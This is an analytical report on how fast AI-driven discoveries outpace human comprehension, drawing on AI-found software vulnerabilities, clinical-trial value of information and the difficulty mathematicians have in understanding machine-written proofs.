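Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements and people can understand 20 a year. An agent that can reach 40 of them finds nearly all 40 in its first year, about twice as many as people can understand in that time, which gives a gap of about 2. In the second year it finds almost nothing, and people finish learning the first 40. If the number of experiments doubles every year, the gap measured in experiments also doubles, even after the discoveries have stopped.

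Newer models can reach more improvements. In METR's test, the two models that made no lasting progress were older than the two that made the most. If each year's model can reach ten more of the 100 improvements, machines produce ten a year after the initial 40, and the gap settles at 0.5 until the agents can reach all 100. Discoveries would arrive in bursts after each release, although frequent releases by several companies could make the total look smooth.

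Extending an agent's reach saves more human time when the agent can already do most of the work. With the rates in the worked example, going from 40% to 50% saves people 1.8 units of effort, while going from 80% to 90% saves 6.9. An agent close to full reach could therefore save researchers a lot of time by finding only a few more improvements.

AI research is a special case because its improvements can make the next agent better. Cunningham and Shetty show that this process sustains itself only if there are enough undiscovered improvements just above the agent's current reach. Suppose an extra ten percentage points of reach lead to discoveries that raise the next agent's reach by eight points. The following increases are 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and the total, including the first ten points, never exceeds 50. If the first ten points instead lead to twelve, the next increase is 14.4, and the increases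 keep growing until the agents can reach everything people can.

Discoveries can also create new opportunities for improvement. Karpathy later reported a second automated run, which cut the training time from 1.8 hours to 1.65, a gain of 8% after the first run's 11%. An agent that had already found all the improvements it could would have gained almost nothing. But Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in the nanoGPT contest, and it adopted two design changes known as "smear" and "backout". *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists both among the contest's earlier improvements. The second run is only suggestive evidence that other people's discoveries had put more improvements within the agent's reach, because the first run may also have stopped before finding everything it could.

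In the example with 100 improvements, suppose that each discovery leads to an average of 0.5 new ones that the agent can find the following year. The agent finds 40, then 20, then 10, and the gap falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5. If each discovery leads to 1.2 new ones, the agent finds 40, then 48, then 58, and the gap grows by 20% a year without any new model. If only human discoveries lead to new ones, the agent's output depends on how much research people continue to do.

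## Decision-relevant findings: software vulnerabilities and clinical trials

Decision theorists have a way to measure how much a finding matters to someone with a choice to make. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after a finding instead of before it. If a is an action, θ is the unknown state of the world, U(a, θ) is the benefit of taking that action in that state, and x is the finding, then

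V = Eₓ[ maxₐ E(U(a, θ) | x) ] − maxₐ E(U(a, θ))

The first term is the average benefit if the person waits for the finding and then makes the best choice based on it. The second is the benefit the person can expect from the best choice based on what they know now.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a year for some condition. Its usual drug helps 50 of them. A new drug would help 70 if it works as hoped and 40 if it does not, and the doctors think it has a 30% chance of working. On average, it would help 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 patients, so they keep using the old one. A trial that showed whether the new drug works would let them switch only if it does. They would then help an average of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56 patients a year, six more than without the trial.

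Now suppose a laboratory discovers how the new drug acts on cells, and the discovery is correct and new. Depending on the result, the doctors would raise their estimate of the chance that the drug works to 32% or lower it to 20%. But the new drug is the better choice only if that chance is above 33%, so the doctors would keep the usual drug either way. The discovery is therefore worth nothing to the hospital, though it might be worth a lot to a chemist designing the next drug.

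A study can be valuable without changing anyone's decision. In the first example, seven trials in ten would show that the new drug is worse, and the hospital would not change its treatment. A count of findings that changed a decision would leave out those seven, although nobody could have known beforehand which trials to skip.

### The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities

Software security has unusually good data on this question, because some organisations count all reported flaws and others count the flaws that attackers use. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker do harm, such as stealing data or taking control of a system. When someone reports one, an authorised organisation can give it a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

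Discovery accelerated more sharply in software vulnerabilities than in any other field METR compared. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase the company is seeing. This can't be confirmed from the catalogue because its entries have no standard label for AI discoveries. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Some of the increase also comes from new records for old flaws, which VulnCheck and the software platform GitHub have both been adding, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

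cURL is a free program that transfers data over the internet. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports 9 vulnerabilities in it for all of 2025 and 36 for 2026 up to 24 June. METR marked 15 of the 36 as AI discoveries, in 14 cases because the finder worked for an AI security company. cURL's developers rated 12 of those 15 vulnerabilities as low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

The number of more serious flaws also rose. Two of the 9 vulnerabilities from 2025 were rated above low severity, compared with 14 of the 36 from the first half of 2026. Only 3 of those 14 were marked as AI discoveries, but people may have used AI to find some of the others without mentioning it.

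By November the year's total had reached 81. Early that month, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the cURL project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg describes how he and the other maintainers classified them.

| Maintainers' verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
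| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only 5 (11%). Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year, because the maintainers had been raising their standard for the lowest rating. Stenberg adds that AI tends to find problems no user has run into.

In September, however, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported a flaw that the maintainers rated high severity. They had published only two others with that rating since 2021. They brought forward the next release because of the new flaw (Stenberg, 2026). That release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, which had not affected its date.

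### Counting the flaws that attackers use

Several organisations list the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. These entries are a reasonable proxy for decision-relevant findings, because many defenders use them to decide what to fix first. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines in June. Organisations now have to start with exploited flaws and with machines that anyone can reach over the internet.

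Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compares VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 with those for the previous six months. Disclosures rose by 45%, while additions to the company's exploited list rose by 10%. The number of exploited flaws per disclosure therefore fell by about a quarter:

1.10 / 1.45 = 0.76

If both rates continued for a year, disclosures would rise by 110% and exploited flaws by 21%. How much the gap grew would depend heavily on whether an analyst counted disclosures or exploited flaws.

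The exploited count appears to have risen faster in the second half of the year. Clubic reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its exploited list by mid-November. The first half accounted for 495 of them, or about 83 a month, which leaves more than 190 a month since then. Disclosures also more than doubled, from roughly 6,000 a month to more than 14,000, so the ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws stayed near 1.4%. If VulnCheck compiled both exploited totals in the same way, exploited flaws and disclosures have grown at about the same pace since the summer. Counting only exploited flaws would still make the output about 70 times smaller, but its growth would no longer look much slower.

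Other lists give different levels. The figures for Google's list come from Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), and those for CISA's from NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). The last column is the software equivalent of the number needed to read.

| Exploited list | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Disclosed flaws for each exploited one |
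|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August | 141 | 431 |
| CISA | January to early November | 283 | about 300 |
| VulnCheck | January to mid-November | 1,363 | about 74 |

Google's last figure is almost six times VulnCheck's, largely because the organisations accept different evidence. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines. CISA had listed only 12 of them.

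The lists also differ on growth. CISA's total rose from 245 in 2025 to 283 in 2026, with almost two months of the year left, while the number of disclosures nearly doubled. The number of exploited flaws on Google's list rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). That 71% increase is close to the growth in disclosures. Google's 127 exploited flaws in 2025 equal 0.26% of that year's 48,150 disclosures, compared with 0.23% for 2026.

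Attackers don't seem to favour or avoid the flaws that AI finds. Garrity identified 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same as the overall rate. But with only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%.

Google's risk ratings show the opposite pattern from cURL's. Google rated 39% of AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the others. Its researchers think this is largely because research programmes often have AI examine important infrastructure. cURL is a single program that its developers have been checking for decades, so they may already have fixed the serious flaws that were easiest to find. Neither sample represents AI-found flaws in general.

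Yields also look low while most findings have yet to be processed. Anthropic announced in May that its models had produced 23,019 findings. When Garrity wrote his report, 126 of them had CVE numbers and attackers had exploited one. Dividing one by 23,019 would greatly understate the share of findings that matter, because most had not yet reached the public catalogue.

### What exploited lists leave out

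Exploitation often comes to light long after disclosure. For flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, the median delay after disclosure was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so many flaws disclosed in June had little time to reach the list before the half-year ended.

The exploited flaws behind the 1.4% also include many disclosed in earlier years, so the figure is not strictly a share of the year's disclosures. A surge in disclosures lowers the ratio at once, but any increase in exploitation comes later. For a fairer comparison, Garrity counted the flaws that attackers had used within 31 days of publication and found about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Early exploitation had therefore hardly changed by midsummer, although exploitation could still rise later.

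Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, objects to dividing the number of exploited vulnerabilities by the number disclosed. The CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of disclosures without affecting the lists of exploited vulnerabilities. Some of the fall in the ratio may therefore reflect this administrative change. This matters less for comparisons within 2026 than across several years, unless many organisations joined during the year.

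Lists of exploited flaws also miss the flaws that people fix in time. Suppose attackers would use 100 of this year's flaws if nobody fixed them. If users repair 40 before an attack, 60 end up on the list, and if they repair 90, only 10 do. There were 100 decision-relevant findings in both cases, but the list is shorter when people fix more flaws in time. Some flaws appear in neither the exploited list nor the CVE count, because cloud companies often repair their own systems without requesting a CVE number.

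One alternative is to count flaws that attackers are likely to exploit. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) classifies a vulnerability as "actionable" if it is on CISA's list or scores above 10% on EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. This count can include flaws that users fix before attackers exploit them. Its accuracy also depends on EPSS, which may be less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of flaw.

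Publishing a flaw can also do harm. The value of information can't fall below zero for someone deciding alone, who can ignore a useless finding, but attackers read disclosures too. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study newly published fixes, which would put people who are slow to install them at greater risk. cURL's maintainers accepted some of this risk on 26 October, when they began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg writes that they were overloaded and hoped to share the work with more people, even though attackers would learn of these flaws slightly earlier.

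### Medical articles that would change practice

Doctors have faced a similar problem for decades. In a 2004 study, Ann McKibbon and colleagues used the number needed to read and traced articles chosen by journals that select and summarise the best clinical research back to the journals that first published them. In internal medicine, four journals supplied more than half of those articles, so a doctor could avoid much unproductive reading by choosing the right journals.

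If 2,000 articles in a speciality include 40 that matter for practice, the number needed to read is 50. If AI-assisted writing then doubles the number of articles to 4,000 but adds only four that matter, the number of useful articles rises by 10%, while the number needed to read rises from 50 to 91. A doctor without a good filter would need 82% more time to find each useful article.

What counts as useful needs a definition. In the 1990s, David Slawson and Allen Shaughnessy, who taught family medicine, proposed selecting "patient-oriented evidence that matters". To qualify, a study has to address a question doctors face in practice and measure something patients care about, such as symptoms or survival. It also has to give doctors a reason to change what they do. The two also suggested a rough formula:

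usefulness = relevance × validity / work

Work is the effort of finding and reading the evidence. Because the formula multiplies relevance by validity, a perfectly valid study with no relevance scores zero, like the laboratory discovery in the hospital example.

Treatment after heart attacks shows why it matters which outcome a study measures. In the 1980s, doctors often gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 a large trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs were more likely to die than those taking a placebo. Studies that measured only heart rhythm could all have been correct and still have encouraged doctors to use a treatment that killed people.

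In the late 1990s, Mark Ebell and colleagues searched medical journals for articles that met all three of Slawson and Shaughnessy's conditions. Fewer than one in twenty original research articles qualified, so the number needed to read was above 20. Most of the template-made health papers described earlier would fail the third condition, because one association in survey data rarely gives a doctor a good reason to change a treatment.

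These yields apply to published articles, so they exclude studies that journals rejected or that nobody wrote up. They also depend on the reader. A family doctor and a heart surgeon could apply the same three conditions to the same journals and choose almost entirely different articles.

### When another trial stops helping

The drug aprotinin reduces bleeding during heart surgery. In 2005, Dean Fergusson and colleagues added its trials to an analysis one at a time, in order of publication, and recalculated the average effect after each. The early trials had established that aprotinin reduced the need for blood transfusions, but researchers then ran dozens more. Their papers usually cited only a small share of the previous trials, so many of the teams may not have realised how much evidence there was.

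Surgeons learned little new about transfusions from each extra trial, while patients in its comparison group went without a drug that would have reduced their bleeding. Yet each trial could have been carefully run and correct, and would have added one to a count of verified results.

The hospital example shows how quickly repeating a trial can lose its value. Suppose a trial favours the new drug 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it does not. One favourable trial raises the doctors' estimate that the drug works from 30% to 63%, so they switch to it. A second trial could still change their minds, because an unfavourable result would bring the estimate back to 30%. After two favourable trials, the estimate is 87%. A third could only raise it to 96% or lower it to 63%, and the doctors would use the new drug either way.

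| Trial | Estimate beforehand | Extra patients helped per 100, on average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 3.4 |
| Second, after one favourable result | 63% | 0.4 |
| Third, after two favourable results | 87% | 0 |

The values of separate trials can't simply be added. The third trial is worth nothing alone, and so is a fourth if the doctors skip the third. But if the doctors ran both and both results were unfavourable, the estimate would return to 30% and the hospital would switch back. Together, the two trials are worth only about 0.1 extra patients per 100, because two unfavourable results in a row are unlikely.

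Some redundancy is therefore useful. The second trial repeats the first, but it protects the hospital from relying on a fluke. These figures understate the value of replication when the first result might come from fraud, a faulty instrument or an unusual group of patients, provided the second team doesn't have the same problem.

Repeated trials can also reveal rare harms. If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 60 patients that is 5%, and for 3,000 it is 0.1%. Fifty trials with 60 treated patients each could together rule out side-effect rates that no single trial was large enough to exclude, even though the trials might look redundant as evidence that the drug works. This requires every trial to record side effects properly.

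Repeating work on software also produces useful findings. Stenberg reports that whenever cURL publishes a set of fixes, many researchers use AI to check them for omissions and to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. A duplicate report adds no new flaw to the catalogue, but it can affect a decision. If two people independently find the same flaw within a week, an attacker could probably find it too, so the maintainers have more reason to hurry.

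The earlier aprotinin trials had not settled a more important question, whether the drug led to more deaths than the alternatives. Most compared it with a placebo or no treatment, and they were generally too small to detect a difference in deaths. In 2007, a large Canadian trial comparing aprotinin with two cheaper drugs stopped early because more of the patients taking aprotinin had died, and the manufacturer suspended sales. This trial changed practice more than the dozens that had repeated the earlier comparisons. European regulators later found problems with the Canadian trial too, and in 2012 they recommended allowing aprotinin again for some heart operations.

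### Who decides, and when

A finding can matter to one person and not to another. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, notes that cURL's developers don't know how people use the program, so they rate a flaw's severity without taking use into account. A flaw in a rarely used feature may be irrelevant to almost everyone but urgent for a company that depends on that feature.

The 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner could therefore yield three different counts of relevant findings. For the maintainers, 41 were relevant because each identified something to fix. For someone who tracks vulnerabilities, 5 were relevant. For ordinary users, the number may be zero, since Stenberg called the findings trivial. Counting a finding if anyone would act on it gives the highest figure, but would also include many routine bug reports.

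Some people can't act on a finding even when it concerns them. At a large American power infrastructure company, a security scanner flagged a copy of cURL's software library on a Windows computer for several known vulnerabilities. Staff asked the cURL project to update the file. Stenberg told them the project couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only that application's makers could safely replace it. The warning was of little use until the company knew which application that was. Counting pieces of information one at a time misses that two can be worth much more together than separately.

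Relevance also changes over time. A minor flaw becomes urgent when attackers start to use it, and a trial loses its importance when doctors stop using the drug it tested. A count of relevant findings from 2026 would therefore differ between January 2027 and 2030. Counts of papers and formal proofs are more stable, apart from retractions and corrections.

The strongest objection to using decision-relevant findings as the main unit is that doing so undervalues basic research. In the 1960s, the microbiologist Thomas Brock found bacteria living in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. His discovery gave few people outside his field a reason to act differently. Two decades later, an enzyme from one of these species made automatic DNA copying practical, and laboratories now use the method to diagnose infections and identify suspects. The formula for the value of information can include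 such future decisions, each weighted by its probability, but nobody in the 1960s could have estimated those probabilities.

Whether a mathematical result is decision-relevant also depends on which decisions count. A proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis would not change a doctor's prescription but could change which problem a number theorist works on next. Counting that choice as a decision would make nearly any result that interests another researcher decision-relevant. If only practical decisions count, the proof adds nothing to the total until someone finds a practical use for it.

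## The human side: papers read, proofs checked and results understood

A number theorist who wants to use a new theorem may need only its statement, while a colleague who wants to adapt the proof may have to study it for weeks. The measured gap therefore depends on what a person must be able to do with a result before the analyst counts it as understood.

People who read a paper learn what it claims. If they check it, they have good reason to believe the claim, and if they understand it, they can explain why the claim is true. They use the paper when they apply it to another problem. Olga Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes results that someone has claimed from those that others have verified and those that mathematicians have understood and absorbed. Bañuelos reports this distinction in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* and considers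 most of OpenAI's October results to be only claims so far.

People don't always read a paper, check its proofs and understand its results in that order. Mathematicians often cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and a reader can grasp the main idea of a proof but miss an error in it.

Understanding is the hardest of the four to observe. Terence Tao says that people who publish a result answer for it and give talks about it, while those who release machine-written proofs don't understand them well enough to do so. An analyst could therefore count a result as understood once somebody can give a talk on it and answer a specialist's questions.

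### Hours per paper

Carol Tenopir and Donald King surveyed the reading habits of American academics for decades. In 2012, scientists and social scientists reported reading about 22 articles a month and spending about half an hour on each, or roughly 130 hours a year. Peer reviewing a paper takes much longer, with a median of five hours per review in a 2018 survey by Publons, a company that kept records of reviewers' work. Both surveys relied on people's own estimates, and neither was specific to mathematics.

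Checking a long proof can take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took until 2014.

Some long technical papers in mathematics take years to review, according to Information Age (2026). That time can include months when the manuscript sits unread, so journal delays are a poor measure of how many hours the checking takes.

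### Ten days on one proof

The best-documented case from autumn 2026 concerns the exact overlaps conjecture, a problem about sets that consist of smaller copies of themselves. The Cantor set, for example, consists of two copies of itself at a third of the size. If the copies have sizes r₁, r₂, …, r_k relative to the whole set, there is a number s for which

r₁^s + r₂^s + … + r_k^s = 1

For the Cantor set, s is about 0.63. The conjecture implies that the dimension of a set on a line, a measure of how fully it fills the line, is s, or 1 if s is above 1. The only exceptions are sets in which two different sequences of shrinking steps produce exactly the same copy.

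Kittle and Kogler (2026), in *The Exact Overlaps Conjecture for Self-Similar Measures on the Real Line*, describe how they reworked a proof by GPT-6 Astra before publishing it. On 27 September, Constantin Kogler asked the model for simpler proofs of two earlier theorems in the field, which it produced in about two hours. He then gave it the conjecture, which it proved in about two and a half hours. Kogler sent the proof to Samuel Kittle, who replaced its second half with an argument based partly on a method of his own, while Kogler rewrote the rest. They chose Kittle's argument to make the paper easier for experts and themselves to understand. They also connected the model's main step to known formulas in probability theory.

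They put the paper online on 7 October, a day after OpenAI released another machine-found proof of the same theorem. Bañuelos, citing a report in the journal Science, writes that the two had worked at full speed for ten days to understand and rewrite the proof.

Ten days is the elapsed time, and nobody recorded the working hours. If Kittle and Kogler both worked on it every day, the total was 20 person-days. That includes writing a paper, which takes longer than understanding a proof. But they had already published research on closely related questions, and the model's write-up was only 16 pages long. A newcomer, or a specialist with a longer proof, would probably have needed more time.

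One anecdote does not establish a rate, and the timing favours quick cases, because nobody could have reported in October that a proof found in late September had taken six months to understand. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* describes a much faster case, in which Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor at UCLA, solved a 42-year-old problem with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings. He checked the argument as it developed, catching errors and steering the model. He had also spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI, which probably helped him to follow the solution.

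Understanding one proof can also shorten the work on the next. The main step in the model's proof on exact overlaps is an inequality about adding random numbers. If two dice total 7, the total doesn't tell you what each one shows, and the inequality limits how much information is lost this way. Kittle and Kogler found that OpenAI's proof relies on a similar inequality but finishes differently. They also had the model write two follow-up documents, one extending the theorem to higher dimensions and the other sharpening the inequality. They say neither contains significant new ideas, so someone who has understood the paper should need much less than ten days for each.

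### Proofs that experts found unreadable

Two weeks after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians were still struggling with the 166-page manuscript, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Most of those who spoke to NPR cited the accompanying Lean code as their reason for believing the proof was correct.

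Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. Readers have to work this out for themselves, even if every line is correct. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, has noticed the same fault when using language models. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he writes that the models write several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing.

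Reactions to the October release were similar. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. As a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised how AI companies were releasing results. Hindustan Times describes the companies' papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds".

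Some machine-written proofs are readable. Thomas Bloom found Astra's proof of Erdős problem 548 short and elegant, and Henry Wilton, who works on group theory, thought after a quick look that the October write-ups varied wildly in quality. Poor writing can also be temporary. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who called OpenAI's paper "terribly written", said that his own AI-influenced work on Navier–Stokes was not very well written either, because he had been forced to rush it out.

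### From days to person-years

If one person needed ten working days to understand each of the 372 result families in the October release, they would need 3,720 days for the whole release, or about 17 years at 220 working days a year. Zvi gives an average of three hours of computing per solution found, or roughly 1,100 hours for 372 solutions.

The table repeats the calculation for less demanding kinds of comprehension, assuming an eight-hour day. The 15 minutes for reading a statement is invented, and the other times come from the Publons survey and the case of Kittle and Kogler.

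| What people do with each family | Time per family | Total person-years | Human hours per hour of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the main statement | 15 minutes | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Review it like an ordinary paper | 5 hours | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Understand it, counting one person's time | 10 days | 17 | 27 |
| Understand it, counting two people's time | 20 days | 34 | 53 |

People could read all the main statements in about 12 working days. A line-by-line check would take much longer than an ordinary review, about five person-years in total at three days per family. That would fall to about three person-years if checkers spent only an hour on each of the roughly 156 results with a formal proof, to confirm that the Lean statement was the right one.

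The computing time is uncertain too. With the earlier estimate of 12,000 hours, which includes failed attempts, understanding the results would take 2.5 human hours per hour of computing instead of 27.

Seventeen person-years of work would take about two hours each if divided equally among the 13,536 mathematics authors whom Contaldi counted on arXiv that September. In practice, only a few specialists could understand any given result that quickly, so the work would be divided very unevenly.

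Wilton is one of those specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that he cares a lot about at least 13 of the problems and expects to need months to check and digest the proofs. At ten days each, 13 proofs would take about seven months, which is consistent with his estimate, though he made it before looking at any of the proofs in detail.

Experts may also find parts of the work familiar. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the collection, recognised a technique of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Multiplying ten days by 372 doesn't account for such overlap among the proofs or with what people already know.

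### Do mathematicians produce theorems or understanding?

The choice between rows in the table reflects an older disagreement about the purpose of mathematics. Fields medalist William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, not just how they prove theorems. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) takes up this view and describes the results that machines now produce as a residue of mathematical work, not its product.

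Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from his own career. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had found the right definitions. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other mathematicians, and one of them helped him settle a well-known conjecture. If we counted theorems, he would get credit for settling the conjecture but not for the definitions, which he considers the better work.

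A published answer can also make understanding less likely. Bessis once announced a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up the proof. He believes that claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone else to write one. Tao compares learning that a problem has a solution to hearing a film's ending, because people can no longer explore the problem as richly. If they are right, a large release of machine-written proofs can increase production while reducing comprehension.

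In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed an open letter about this danger. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* gives the letter's title as "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to Bañuelos, the signatories fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers will destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

There is also a good case for valuing results that nobody understands. Idrissi largely agrees with Thurston but argues that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof explains little. Mathematicians already rely on such knowledge when they use the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof fills thousands of pages in hundreds of articles. Very few people have ever understood all of it, but many have used the classification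 to prove other theorems. A checked answer can also stop people from spending years trying to prove something false.

CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a commentary by the mathematician David Manderscheid, argues that people can't apply mathematics if they don't know why it works. The classification shows that this is too strong, at least within mathematics. His example of faster MRI scans is more convincing. Researchers found a way to build an image from far fewer measurements by combining ideas from several areas of mathematics, which they could not have done knowing only the statements of existing theorems.

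The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also thinks that much of the benefit comes from understanding. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 families could do new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that people might instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

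Much of the disagreement is therefore about which use of a theorem matters. Someone who needs only the statement can get it in 15 minutes, while someone who needs the method may take ten days. At eight hours a day, that is 320 times as long. An analyst who switches from counting statements to counting methods thus makes the gap between machine production and human understanding 320 times as large, even though nothing about the machine has changed.

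Thurston's view, taken literally, also changes what counts as production. If the product of mathematics is understanding, a proof adds nothing to production until someone understands it. Production could then never exceed comprehension, and the gap between them would disappear by definition. People who worry about the gap have to treat an unread theorem as valuable, if only as something people could learn from.

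### Can machines speed up human comprehension?

Machines have already made some checking much faster. An AI solution to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials, appeared in July 2026. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the proof had passed a Lean check by the time he woke up. For the exact overlaps paper, four copies of Astra working in parallel took about 9.5 hours to write 47,000 lines of Lean, including proofs of the earlier results the paper depends on.

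Most scientific papers can't be checked this way because they rely on experiments and data, but AI reviewers can still look for mistakes in them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing the text or deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. Litvak cites another test with papers from eight subject areas, in which the best configuration found 71.6% of the planted errors.

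Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. The general-purpose models together caught 91. If they had missed errors independently, at the rates Litvak reports, they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The shortfall supports Idrissi's practice of taking other models' objections seriously without treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

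Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell from his results how much time AI review saves. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and found 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers. If a person needed five minutes per comment, assessing the comments on one paper would take more than four hours, nearly as long as the median human review. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release, it labelled at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". An expert would still have to examine the proof to find out whether the model was right.

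Faster checking may even reduce understanding. Physics World reports that Bessis thinks using Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from proofs. One plausible reason is that referees used to have to study a proof to check it, and so learned how it worked. For example, nine mathematicians verified OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. On the day of the announcement, Will Sawin calculated an explicit figure for how much better the new arrangements were than Erdős had expected, and others soon improved it.

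AI can also help people understand results directly, but there is less evidence for this. Before Kogler tried the exact overlaps conjecture, Astra had given him self-contained proofs, 8 and 10 pages long, of two important earlier theorems. Short proofs like these might save a student weeks, although nobody has measured this. Researchers could test it by giving some specialists the original papers and others the machine-written versions, then comparing how long each group needs before they can answer questions about the proofs.

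The Caltech Mathathon, a student competition at the California Institute of Technology, has adopted a similar aim. The organisers originally planned to have 100 teams use AI to attack open problems. After thousands of people signed a letter of protest, they changed the task to finding new proofs of old results, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. One organiser has been collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one from 1963 that runs to more than 250 pages. Under the plan, teams get 40 hours to work on the problems, and some get another two months to revise and write up their results with mentors.
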